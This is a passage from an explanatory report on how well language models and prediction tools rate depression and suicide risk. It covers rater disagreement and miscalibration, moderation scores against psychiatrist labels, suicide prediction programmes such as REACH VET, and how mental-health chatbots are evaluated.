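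Lin then divided the variance in the summed scores into components, using the 330 raters that took weighted averages. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% arose because changing the answer format shifted different models' scores by different amounts, and 8.1% arose because models differed in how they scored particular participants relative to the others. Participants account for at most 31% of the variance, even when every component that involves them is included.

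These shares depend on which raters are in the pool, and Lin deliberately included a wide range, some of them very small models. But whichever developer's models Lin left out, model choice still explained at least 1.9 times as much variance as stable differences between participants.

Lin then ran the locked analysis once on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, which used an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. Model choice explained 26.2% of the variance, and differences between participants explained 13.0%. The raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of people.

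Human raters also disagree. Lin describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews. Psychiatry later adopted explicit criteria and structured interviews. Lin did not have clinicians rate the DAIC-WOZ transcripts, so the experiment can't show whether LLMs disagree more than clinicians would.

### Equal AUC, different decisions

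Raters can rank people about equally well and still make very different decisions, as two of the models did. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.81 and Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.80. Lin reports how many people each model would flag, and how many cases it would miss, in a group of 100 people with 30 cases. A case is a person with a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more. The other figures below are calculated from those counts.

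| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged, of 100 | 24 | 80 |
| Cases found, of 30 | 16 | 29 |
| False alarms, of 70 non-cases | 8 | 51 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 97% |
| Specificity | 89% | 27% |
| PPV | 67% | 36% |

A clinic that used Qwen would miss almost half its cases, while one that used Mistral would flag most of its healthy patients. The two models have similar AUCs, so comparing AUCs alone would not reveal this difference.

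AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they have all shifted up or down. Suppose four people score 4, 6, 8 and 12, and the last two are cases. The AUC is a perfect 1, but a cutoff of 10 flags only one of the cases. If every score rises by five points, the AUC stays the same, but the cutoff now flags both cases and one healthy person.

Lin defines a rater's offset as the average amount by which its scores exceed PHQ-8 scores, and compares a rater with a large offset to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. A curve based on the offset alone accounted for 91% of the variation in how many people the raters flagged. Around the middle of the curve, raters flagged about 13 more people in every 100 for each extra point of offset. Lin acknowledges that part of this relationship is true by construction, because the offset and the number flagged both summarise the same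 scores.

Lin picked Qwen and Mistral for the unusually large gap between them, but large gaps are common. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs with AUCs within 0.02 of each other typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share of people they flagged.

### Sensitivity to prompts

Some changes that moved the offset had no clinical meaning. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day", the share of people flagged moved by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by 85 in the worst case. Telling the models to count unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share by a median of 27 points. That shift is easier to defend because the instruction changes what the model has to judge. Addressing the model as a psychiatrist had a smaller effect, changing about 7% of decisions.

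The software that runs the model can also affect its decisions. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B a second time from a compressed file with a different program, and a median of 21% of decisions changed under otherwise identical settings. A hospital that made this switch to save memory might not think of it as changing the test.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, also list prompt sensitivity among the main unresolved problems of using LLMs to measure psychological states. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), two models rated depression as less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English.

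Developers often report that a rater is internally consistent, meaning that its ratings of the eight symptoms rise and fall together, but this check does not detect these problems. Lin's raters were very consistent, yet across raters consistency had almost no relation to AUC (a correlation of 0.02). A model's ratings can be consistent because they all reflect one general impression of the person, as the ratings by Campbell and Fiske's schoolchildren probably did. Rewording the request was a better check, because raters whose scores changed little across wordings tended to have higher AUCs. However, choosing the most stable rater worked no better than using the questionnaire's own wording with digits.

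Lin's study also did not show that its raters measured depression in particular. Only 4% of them correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). But the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 with each other in this group, so the data could hardly have distinguished the two conditions.

### How many people, and which people

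Two raters can disagree because one flags more people than the other, or because they pick different people. Let *x* be the share of people whom only rater A flags and *y* the share whom only rater B flags. They disagree about *x* + *y*, and their flagging rates differ by |*x* − *y*|. The sum of two numbers always equals their difference plus twice the smaller one, which gives the identity Lin uses:

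disagreement = difference in flagging rates + 2 × the smaller of *x* and *y*

Qwen flags 24 people in 100 and Mistral flags 80, so they disagree about at least 56. Each person flagged only by Qwen adds two disagreements to that minimum, so two such people would bring the total to 60.

Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 had 40% disagreement. Because they flagged people at different rates, 38 points of that were unavoidable, leaving only about 2 points. The lenient raters flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus others.

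The raters disagree about who is most depressed, as well as where to draw the line. Lin equalised the flagging rates by having each rater flag its highest-scoring people, up to the number who had screened positive on the PHQ-8. The raters still decided differently about 18% of participants. For every 100 participants, each rater flagged about 30 people, about nine of whom the other rater did not flag.

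The method of selection also changed which people the raters disagreed about. At the cutoff of 10, almost half of the disagreements were about people who had reported few or no symptoms. When both raters had the same number of places to fill, they disagreed on 9% of these people, compared with 27% of those who had scored between 10 and 14. In a service with a fixed number of appointments, raters would therefore be most likely to disagree about people with moderate depression.

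### What forty questionnaires can repair

If most of the disagreement comes from misplaced cutoffs, a clinic can reset them by asking a few dozen of its own patients to complete the PHQ-8, comparing their answers with the rater's scores and choosing a new cutoff. Lin simulated this 200 times, each time using 40 randomly chosen participants and testing the new cutoff on everyone else. The table shows three of the five rules. Disagreement and accuracy are averages over raters, while sensitivity and specificity are medians, so the columns do not combine exactly.

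| Rule | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cutoff of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the average over-rating | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Flag the same share as the 40 questionnaires | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of the 40's positive screens | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Matching the share of positive screens halved the disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, though a program that flagged nobody would have been right about roughly 70% of these people. The recalibrated raters also missed more cases. Subtracting the average over-rating produced slightly less disagreement but missed most of the cases. A clinic has to decide how many missed cases it will accept before it can choose a rule.

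Different raters still reached different decisions for about one person in five, and using 80 questionnaires did not help. A new cutoff doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't reconcile raters that rank people differently. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, found the same limit when they had 11 models rate recorded accounts from 1,437 people. Rescaling the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cut its average error from 10.95 points to 8.25, but its correlation with the participants' own reports rose only from 0.426 to 0.434.

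Recalibration may not carry over to a new setting. When Lin subtracted the average over-rating in the original interviews from the ratings of the 86 new ones, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% of participants who had screened positive. Reusing the cutoffs that had matched the share of positive screens in the original interviews came closer, flagging 37%.

A clinic could instead run many raters and refer people to a human whenever the raters disagree. When at least 80% of the recalibrated raters had to agree, they decided 71% of cases, and the majority was right in about 86% of those. But the cases set aside for review included 21 of the 45 people who had screened positive and only 22 of the 104 who had not. The approach works mainly because it refers the hard cases to a human, so it saves less work than one might expect from its accuracy. Lin added the recalibration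 analyses after seeing the main results, and they still need to be tested at independent clinics.

### Larger and newer models

The largest of Lin's models had 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots. The licence on the interviews required Lin to process them locally. Lin also read the answer probabilities directly, without letting the models reason first. Larger models ranked people better and their results varied less between configurations, but the share of people flagged by the largest models still varied by tens of percentage points.

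Frontier models rank patients well. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, a Claude Sonnet model and three other models rate 204 clinical interviews on the Hamilton depression scale. Gemini's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.84 and Claude's at 0.85, but both were off by more than three points on average. Vail and colleagues interpret the error as a steady offset, the same fault that Lin found in small models.

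Better instructions did not reliably remove the error. When Vail and colleagues added expert scoring conventions to the prompt, the average error of an open OpenAI model fell from 3.2 points to 2.7, but Gemini's rose from 3.3 to 3.8. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.867 with experts on depression interviews from clinical trials, but rank correlation, like AUC, does not show whether scores are consistently too high or too low.

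*Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with much smaller open models on DAIC-WOZ. The small models did better on most measures when a program split each interview into themes such as family and work and gave more weight to the model's more confident judgements. How a developer organises the task can therefore matter more than a large difference in model size.

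Training on thousands of labelled conversations doesn't guarantee a good cutoff either. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to estimate PHQ-9 totals from users' chats with Ash, a therapy chatbot. They all work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and hold equity in it. The AUC was 0.88, but specificity at the usual cutoff was only 0.64. Of 29 people with minimal symptoms, the model placed one in the right severity band and ten in the moderate band or higher. More than 80% of the users had scored 10 or above, which skewed the model's estimates toward depression.

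These studies show that offsets persist in stronger models, but none of them varied models, wordings and formats together as Lin did. The amount of disagreement between well-chosen frontier raters is still unknown.

### Moderation services as measures of suicide risk

Grading is more urgent for suicide risk, because a passing wish to be dead calls for a different response than a plan does. For example, *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) uses the C-SSRS to classify a wish to be dead and non-specific suicidal thoughts as "at risk", and thoughts that include a method, an intent or a plan as "high risk".

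Many chatbot developers rely on moderation services for this job. These are programs that check text against a platform's content rules, and OpenAI's returns numerical scores for several kinds of self-harm content. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, asked how well such scores track clinical severity. They collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist placed each post in one of four levels based on the C-SSRS:

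- Indicator: the post mentions suicide but gives no sign that its author is at risk (127 posts).
- Ideation: the author expresses passive thoughts or hopelessness without a plan (54 posts).
- Behavior: the author is actively considering suicide and mentions a method or access to one (123 posts).
- Attempt: the post describes an attempt or suggests that one is imminent (212 posts).

Krishnan and colleagues converted the moderation scores into these levels using cutoffs they set by hand. They judged the results by F1, which is twice the number of cases found, divided by the sum of flags and true cases. A perfect tool scores 1. The hypothetical screening tool in the first section raised 170 flags and found 80 of 100 cases, so its F1 is 160 ÷ 270, or 0.59.

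The moderation service reached an F1 of 0.860 when separating the two lower levels from the two upper ones. But a program that called every post severe would score 0.787, because 335 of the 516 posts are in the upper levels.

The service did much worse at telling the four levels apart. Its macro F1 was 0.395, with an F1 of 0.712 for Attempt and 0.175 for Ideation. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each level, so the 54 Ideation posts count as much as the 212 Attempt posts. The service rated 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. A platform that acted on these results would treat many people with passive thoughts as emergencies.

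The researchers then gave several LLMs a prompt, written by the psychiatrist, that defined each level and explained the distinctions between them.

| Method | F1, upper against lower levels | Macro F1, four levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.860 | 0.395 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.836 | 0.562 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.773 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.789 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.855 | 0.498 |

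Every LLM in the table graded severity better than the moderation service, but none separated upper from lower levels as well as the service did. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, did better at both tasks than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Asking Haiku to reason step by step lowered its macro F1 to 0.435. On 405 short statements written by a clinician, however, step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy from 0.721 to 0.765, though GPT-5.5 did best. Kaliosis and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort slightly improved GPT-5's estimates. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the text, and it may hurt accuracy on long, rambling posts.

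*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 33 models in high-risk mental health conversations, also found that no model was best on every measure. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, and Claude Fable 5 had the best score on the combined risk items.

### Harmful content and people at risk

The moderation service may have graded severity badly because its makers built it to judge whether a text breaks a platform's rules, whereas a clinician judges how much danger the text's author is in. Krishnan and colleagues point out that researchers call both tasks "suicide content detection", although the tasks involve different constructs.

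The harmfulness of a text can differ from the danger its author is in. Someone who encourages strangers to harm themselves produces very harmful content but may be in no danger, while someone who writes a gentle goodbye may break no rule but need help at once. One of the service's scores measures whether a text gives instructions for self-harm, and it barely varied with the psychiatrist's ratings. This makes sense for a content filter, since such instructions endanger readers regardless of the author's state.

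### How far the suicide results reach

Jungjin Kim, the psychiatrist who labelled the posts, is one of the three authors and also wrote the prompt and the definitions of the levels. A model that follows Kim's prompt therefore has an advantage in matching Kim's labels. Kim wrote the prompt before labelling any posts, so it could not be tuned to the labels, but both still reflect Kim's point of view. Two other psychiatrists labelled 20 of the posts and never differed from Kim by more than one level. The other 496 labels are Kim's judgement alone. Krishnan and colleagues say the most useful next step would be for a second clinical team to write its own definitions and label the posts independently.

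The moderation service also differs from the LLMs in both its design and its lack of clinical definitions to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash's macro F1 varied by only about 0.02 across three versions of the clinical prompt. But the study didn't test the models with a prompt that left out the definitions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the clinical wording. Fitting the moderation service's cutoffs to data might also have improved its result.

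Kim had posts but no interviews, medical histories or later outcomes, so the scores measure agreement with a psychiatrist's reading of a text and do not show who went on to attempt suicide. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) instead judged models against people's own ratings of how serious a past experience had been. Those models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old. They had more difficulty with suicidality than with partner violence or substance misuse.

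Every post came from a forum about suicide, and the researchers sought out posts from under-represented levels. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms the same tools would raise on an ordinary platform, where most messages contain no sign of risk.

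## From a risk score to an intervention

Suicide attempts are rare in almost every population a service might screen, so even a tool with high sensitivity and specificity can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. It may still be worth using, depending on what happens to those people.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a health service scores 100,000 patients, of whom 100 will attempt suicide in the next year. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 80 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 patients, or 4,995 people. Of the 5,075 people flagged, 80 will attempt suicide, which is a PPV of 1.6%.

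For any base rate *p*, the formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

When *p* is tiny, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true positives. This is easier to see in odds. Before scoring, the odds that a given patient will make an attempt are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies the odds by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so they become 16 to 999. The flag is informative because it raises the estimated risk about sixteenfold, but the risk is still small.

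The same tool would have a much higher PPV in a high-risk clinic. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 6.5% of patients self-harmed within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, and 2.1% within four weeks. The table shows how the tool would perform on 100,000 people in each situation.

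| Population and window | True cases | Cases found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General patients, one year | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| After psychiatric discharge, one year | 6,500 | 5,200 | 4,675 | 53% |
| After psychiatric discharge, four weeks | 2,100 | 1,680 | 4,895 | 26% |

Shortening the window to four weeks removes two-thirds of the true cases but leaves the number of false alarms almost unchanged, so the PPV halves. Some of the extra false alarms are people who will self-harm in week five or later. But a hospital deciding whom to call this week needs the short window, so Spittal and colleagues doubt that services would see the high PPVs of one-year forecasts.

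### What prediction models achieve

Real tools are less sensitive than the invented one. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine learning models, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or national registers. The outcomes were deaths and hospital-treated self-harm, so the results don't depend on self-reports.

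| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Case-control studies compare people known to have self-harmed with people chosen as controls, which tends to exaggerate a model's accuracy. Cohort studies follow everyone in a defined group, so their results are closer to real use. In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die.

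The PPVs in the table are also fairly generous because they are based on an annual suicide rate of 0.7%, which is found only in high-risk groups. In two of the largest studies in the review, each with more than 3.5 million records from US mental health patients, the PPV for suicide within 90 days was 0.3%.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen for risk or to decide who gets treatment, and are no better than the paper risk scales that many clinical guidelines advise against. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

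However, the low sensitivity is partly due to the choice of threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, the reviewers used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores. For a rare outcome, this fixes the specificity at about 95%, however good the model is. A lower threshold would catch more cases but reduce the PPV even further.

A month later, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models, including ones built with traditional statistics. In tests on new data, the median C index, which is equivalent to the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.81, comparable to models in other areas of medicine, such as heart disease. Five models both ranked people well and had adequate calibration. One, OxMIS, estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. The other four,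 from a US group led by the psychiatrist Gregory Simon, predict suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a medical visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that the evidence does not support blanket criticism of suicide prediction.

Their own figures weaken this defence. Of the models, 92% had never been tested on outside data, and developers had checked the calibration of only 15. Even among the five successes, Simon's two models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk two- to fourfold in the top 0.5% of scores. A programme with few places would choose its patients from that group.

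The two reviews disagree more about the alternative to prediction models than about how well the models perform. Spittal and colleagues want clinicians to assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed and offer them all effective aftercare. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply, in effect, that services with limited resources must choose among patients somehow, and that clinicians now do so by unaided judgement, which is subject to the same base rates. England's guideline body, NICE, sides with the sceptics and advises against using prediction tools after self-harm, though Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that its evidence review included only two studies. Settling this dispute requires evidence on what happened to patients when a health service acted on the scores, which measures of accuracy don't provide.

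### REACH VET

Much of that evidence comes from REACH VET, a programme that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run since 2017. Once a month, software scores the suicide risk of every patient who has received VA care in the past two years, using diagnoses, medication, use of services and previous attempts. It flags the top 0.1% at each VA facility, or about 6,800 patients a month in 2021 according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator informs the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. The clinician and patient may then write a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do and whom to call in a crisis.

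*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* puts the model's PPV for suicide at 0.05%, or one flagged patient in 2,000, and reports that 98.1% of the deaths occurred among patients it had not flagged. The model flags only one patient in a thousand, so it can't find most of the deaths, but the 1.9% it finds is about 19 times what choosing patients at random would find. The PPV is low partly because the model predicts only 30 days ahead. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months.

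Measuring the benefit is harder, because people tend to get flagged when they are at their worst, and many would improve anyway. To account for this, McCarthy and colleagues compared each flagged patient's record in the six months before and after the flag, and did the same for patients just below the cutoff, who received no outreach. They then ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and repeated both comparisons.

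After the programme began, the share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points, while the share among patients just below the cutoff fell by 4, a difference of 6 points. In the earlier period, the two falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. The programme might explain the 2-point gap between these differences. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the full 10-point fall would have been attributed to the programme.

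Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate from 2 points to 5, a surprisingly large change for two variables. The groups' trends also differed slightly before the flags. The programme probably reduced documented attempts, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Flagged patients were also more likely to receive a new safety plan and had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Part of the difficulty was reaching patients. At the end of 2018, clinicians were getting through to about 61% of those flagged.

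There is no evidence yet that REACH VET prevents deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years. They found a hazard ratio for suicide of 0.92 at 24 months, where a value below 1 means fewer deaths than expected. The 95% interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the programme could have cut suicides by almost a third or raised them by almost a quarter. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

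Policymakers are promoting the model before there is a clearer answer. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the model has flagged more than 130,000 veterans and that a new funding law encourages the VA to use predictive modelling, despite criticism of the programme's treatment of women. The VA has also been updating the model. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a second version with 650 predictors, and Government Executive (2025) reports that the new risk factors include military sexual trauma and violence by a partner.

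### Alerts to clinicians

A score can also prompt a clinician while the patient is in the room. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not routinely ask patients about suicide. The researchers knew of no earlier randomised trial of such a system. At check-in, the software calculated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to either a pop-up window on the clinician's screen or a line in the patient summary noting an elevated risk score. Clinicians could ignore the line in the summary without clicking anything.

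Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and in 4% of the 307 with the passive notice. They documented an assessment in 22% of the pop-up visits and 4% of the passive-notice visits. A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment in 8% of visits. Pop-ups therefore change what clinicians do, although more than half of them still led to no assessment.

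The trial could not show whether the assessments helped anyone, because the records contain no suicidal thoughts, attempts or related emergency visits in either group during the following 30 days. If the model were well calibrated, its average predicted risk of about 3.3% would mean roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the gap is so large that the model probably overstated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin. The Vanderbilt group had run the model live on 77,973 patients in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). They found that its performance varied by setting and warned that hospitals should recalibrate it before using it somewhere new.

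Each alert also takes a clinician's time. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work depends on the threshold, on how the clinic handles repeated alerts for one patient, and on how often clinicians already know about the risk. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, September 2026) describes a plan for another alert system, for use in emergency departments.

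### Schools and social media

The evidence is much thinner outside hospitals. There are some figures on false alarms in school monitoring, and officials in one Kansas district dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts, but these figures don't show how many at-risk students the software missed. Staff in Vancouver, Washington, credit the alerts with finding struggling students. They may well be right, but nobody knows how many of those students a teacher, a friend or an extra counsellor would have noticed anyway. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 review by the research organisation RAND that found little evidence of either benefit or harm from such software.

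Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos in 2017. Company reviewers check what the software flags, and they can send the user information about sources of help or ask the local emergency services to visit. In 2018 Facebook said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people within a year. This figure does not show how many of those people were in danger, how many benefited from the visit, or how many users who were never flagged went on to harm themselves.

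### What each kind of error costs

A false alarm may do little harm if the response is a check-in call from a nurse. The patient may be puzzled or mildly annoyed, and some will be glad of the call. The harm is much greater if police take the person to hospital for an assessment against their will. Lurye reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations of students. Some of these students may have been in real danger, but any who were not were detained because software had flagged something they wrote.

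False alarms can also lead to missed cases later. Someone who has had an unwanted police visit after writing about despair has a good reason to keep quiet next time, and friends who hear about the visit may keep quiet too. A tool's sensitivity and PPV don't measure this loss of trust. Chatbot companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to escalate a conversation.

A missed case may end in death or serious injury. The tool isn't responsible for every such outcome, since the person might have gone unnoticed without it. But it does make things worse if staff take a low score to mean that a patient is safe. Spittal and colleagues worry about this false reassurance. By their figures, about 16% of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm harm themselves again within a year. Among those whom a typical model from the cohort studies rates as low risk, the chance is still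 about 10%.

### When a low PPV is good enough

Defenders of prediction argue that a low PPV is acceptable if the response is cheap and kind. Medicine often works this way. US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke reaches a threshold between 0.6% and 2%, although almost none of them would have a stroke that year without the drugs. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues) makes this comparison and calculates how accurate a suicide model must be to justify follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT).

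A simple rule captures most of their reasoning. Let *r* be the share of attempts that a response prevents, *H* the harm done by one attempt, and *C* the full cost of responding to one flagged person, including any harm to people who were never at risk. Responding is worthwhile if PPV × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means that:

minimum PPV = *C* ÷ (*r* × *H*)

Ross and colleagues assume that assessing each flagged patient costs $76. The calls cost another $96 and prevent 17% of attempts, while CBT costs $1,088 and prevents 53%. An *H* of about $130,000, which covers medical costs and lost years of healthy life, reproduces the thresholds from their much more detailed model. The last row adds an invented $1,000 of harm per flag, for distress or lost trust.

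| Response | *C* | *r* | Minimum PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up calls | $172 | 17% | 0.8% |
| CBT | $1,164 | 53% | 1.7% |
| Follow-up calls that also do $1,000 of harm | $1,172 | 17% | 5.3% |

The invented tool at the start of this section, with its PPV of 1.6%, would justify the calls but fall just short of justifying CBT. A low PPV is therefore not in itself a reason to reject a tool. But Ross and colleagues had no data on harms such as stigma in primary care patients and left them out, and the last row shows that even a moderate amount of harm raises the required PPV nearly sevenfold.

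The value of *r* is just as uncertain. The estimates for calls and CBT come mainly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. They may not apply to someone a computer flagged after a doctor's visit about a bad knee.

Simon's group tested low-cost responses on a wider population in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), a trial that randomised 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. The trial offered one group care management, mostly through online messages, and a second group brief online training in skills such as mindfulness and paced breathing. A third group received only usual care. Over 18 months, care management made no significant difference to self-harm, but the skills training increased it compared with usual care (hazard ratio 1.29,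 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64).

If *r* is zero or negative, no PPV is high enough. Simon and colleagues said that the findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (Psychiatric News, 2022). That is fair, but identifying risk has little value without an effective response. REACH VET may also lack one. Ross and colleagues require a PPV for suicide death of only 0.07% over a year to justify phone calls, and the suicide rate among REACH VET's flagged patients passed that level within six months. REACH VET is accurate enough by this standard, but how many deaths its outreach can prevent remains an open question.

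### Which responses meet the condition

Follow-up contact after an emergency visit is the best candidate for an intervention. It is cheap, few people would resent it, and it reduced repeat attempts in the nine trials behind Ross and colleagues' estimate. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* lists a US analysis in which sending postcards after such visits saved money, while adding phone calls cost $4,300 per year of life saved.

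CBT also meets the condition for people who have recently harmed themselves, but they don't need a risk score to qualify. Their base rate is 16%, and even those whom a model rates as low risk have a 10% risk, both far above the 1.7% threshold. This supports the advice of Spittal and colleagues to offer effective care to all such patients. A score could still help decide whom to treat first when there are too few therapists, as Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue. In primary care, the base rate is well below the threshold, so nobody would qualify for CBT without a score, but a score can identify a group likely to benefit.

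Outreach like REACH VET's is reasonable to try because it is mild and probably reduces suicide attempts. Prompting a doctor to ask about suicide takes little effort, but its effect on attempts is unknown. The online skills training does not work.

A risk score alone does not justify police visits or involuntary assessments. Even if a forced assessment prevented half of all attempts and its cost and harm together came to only $10,000, the minimum PPV would be about 15%, almost ten times that of the hypothetical tool. A trained person who reads the context and speaks to the individual can rule out many false alarms before anyone calls the police.

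## How chatbots are tested and where they fail

A chatbot answers a person in distress within seconds, usually before anyone with training has read the message. Researchers judge those answers by several standards, and how well a chatbot does depends heavily on which one they use.

Clinical trials measure symptoms, for example by testing whether PHQ-9 totals fall further among people who use the chatbot than among people who don't. Other researchers ask how empathic the chatbot seemed, or how strong a therapeutic alliance (the trust and collaboration between patient and therapist) it formed. Some check whether it keeps to a method of therapy. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, used artificial users and clinical experts to examine how well a GPT-4o chatbot delivered behavioural activation,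 a treatment that encourages people to take up rewarding activities again. In safety tests, researchers present a crisis and record whether the chatbot notices it, asks about it and directs the person to human help.

A chatbot can meet one standard and fail another. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that an open model expressed empathy in nearly every reply to messages that disclosed suicide risk, but named a specific source of help in only 41%. By contrast, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which LLMs followed CBT guidelines more closely than human peer counsellors did but showed less empathy.

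Many developers fall short of these standards. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots, 18 of which used language metrics. One such metric, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference answer, so advising someone to stay alone tonight would score almost as well as advising them not to. None of the 20 studies reported a registered randomised trial, and none systematically audited its chatbot in high-risk situations.

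### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence on symptoms comes from Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College laboratory has developed since 2019 by training an LLM on therapy dialogues. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. They measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. In the second month, participants could still open a conversation, but the app no longer prompted them.

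Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. In the eating disorder group, worries about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures are changes within the group that used the chatbot, Therabot, and some of the improvement would have happened without it.

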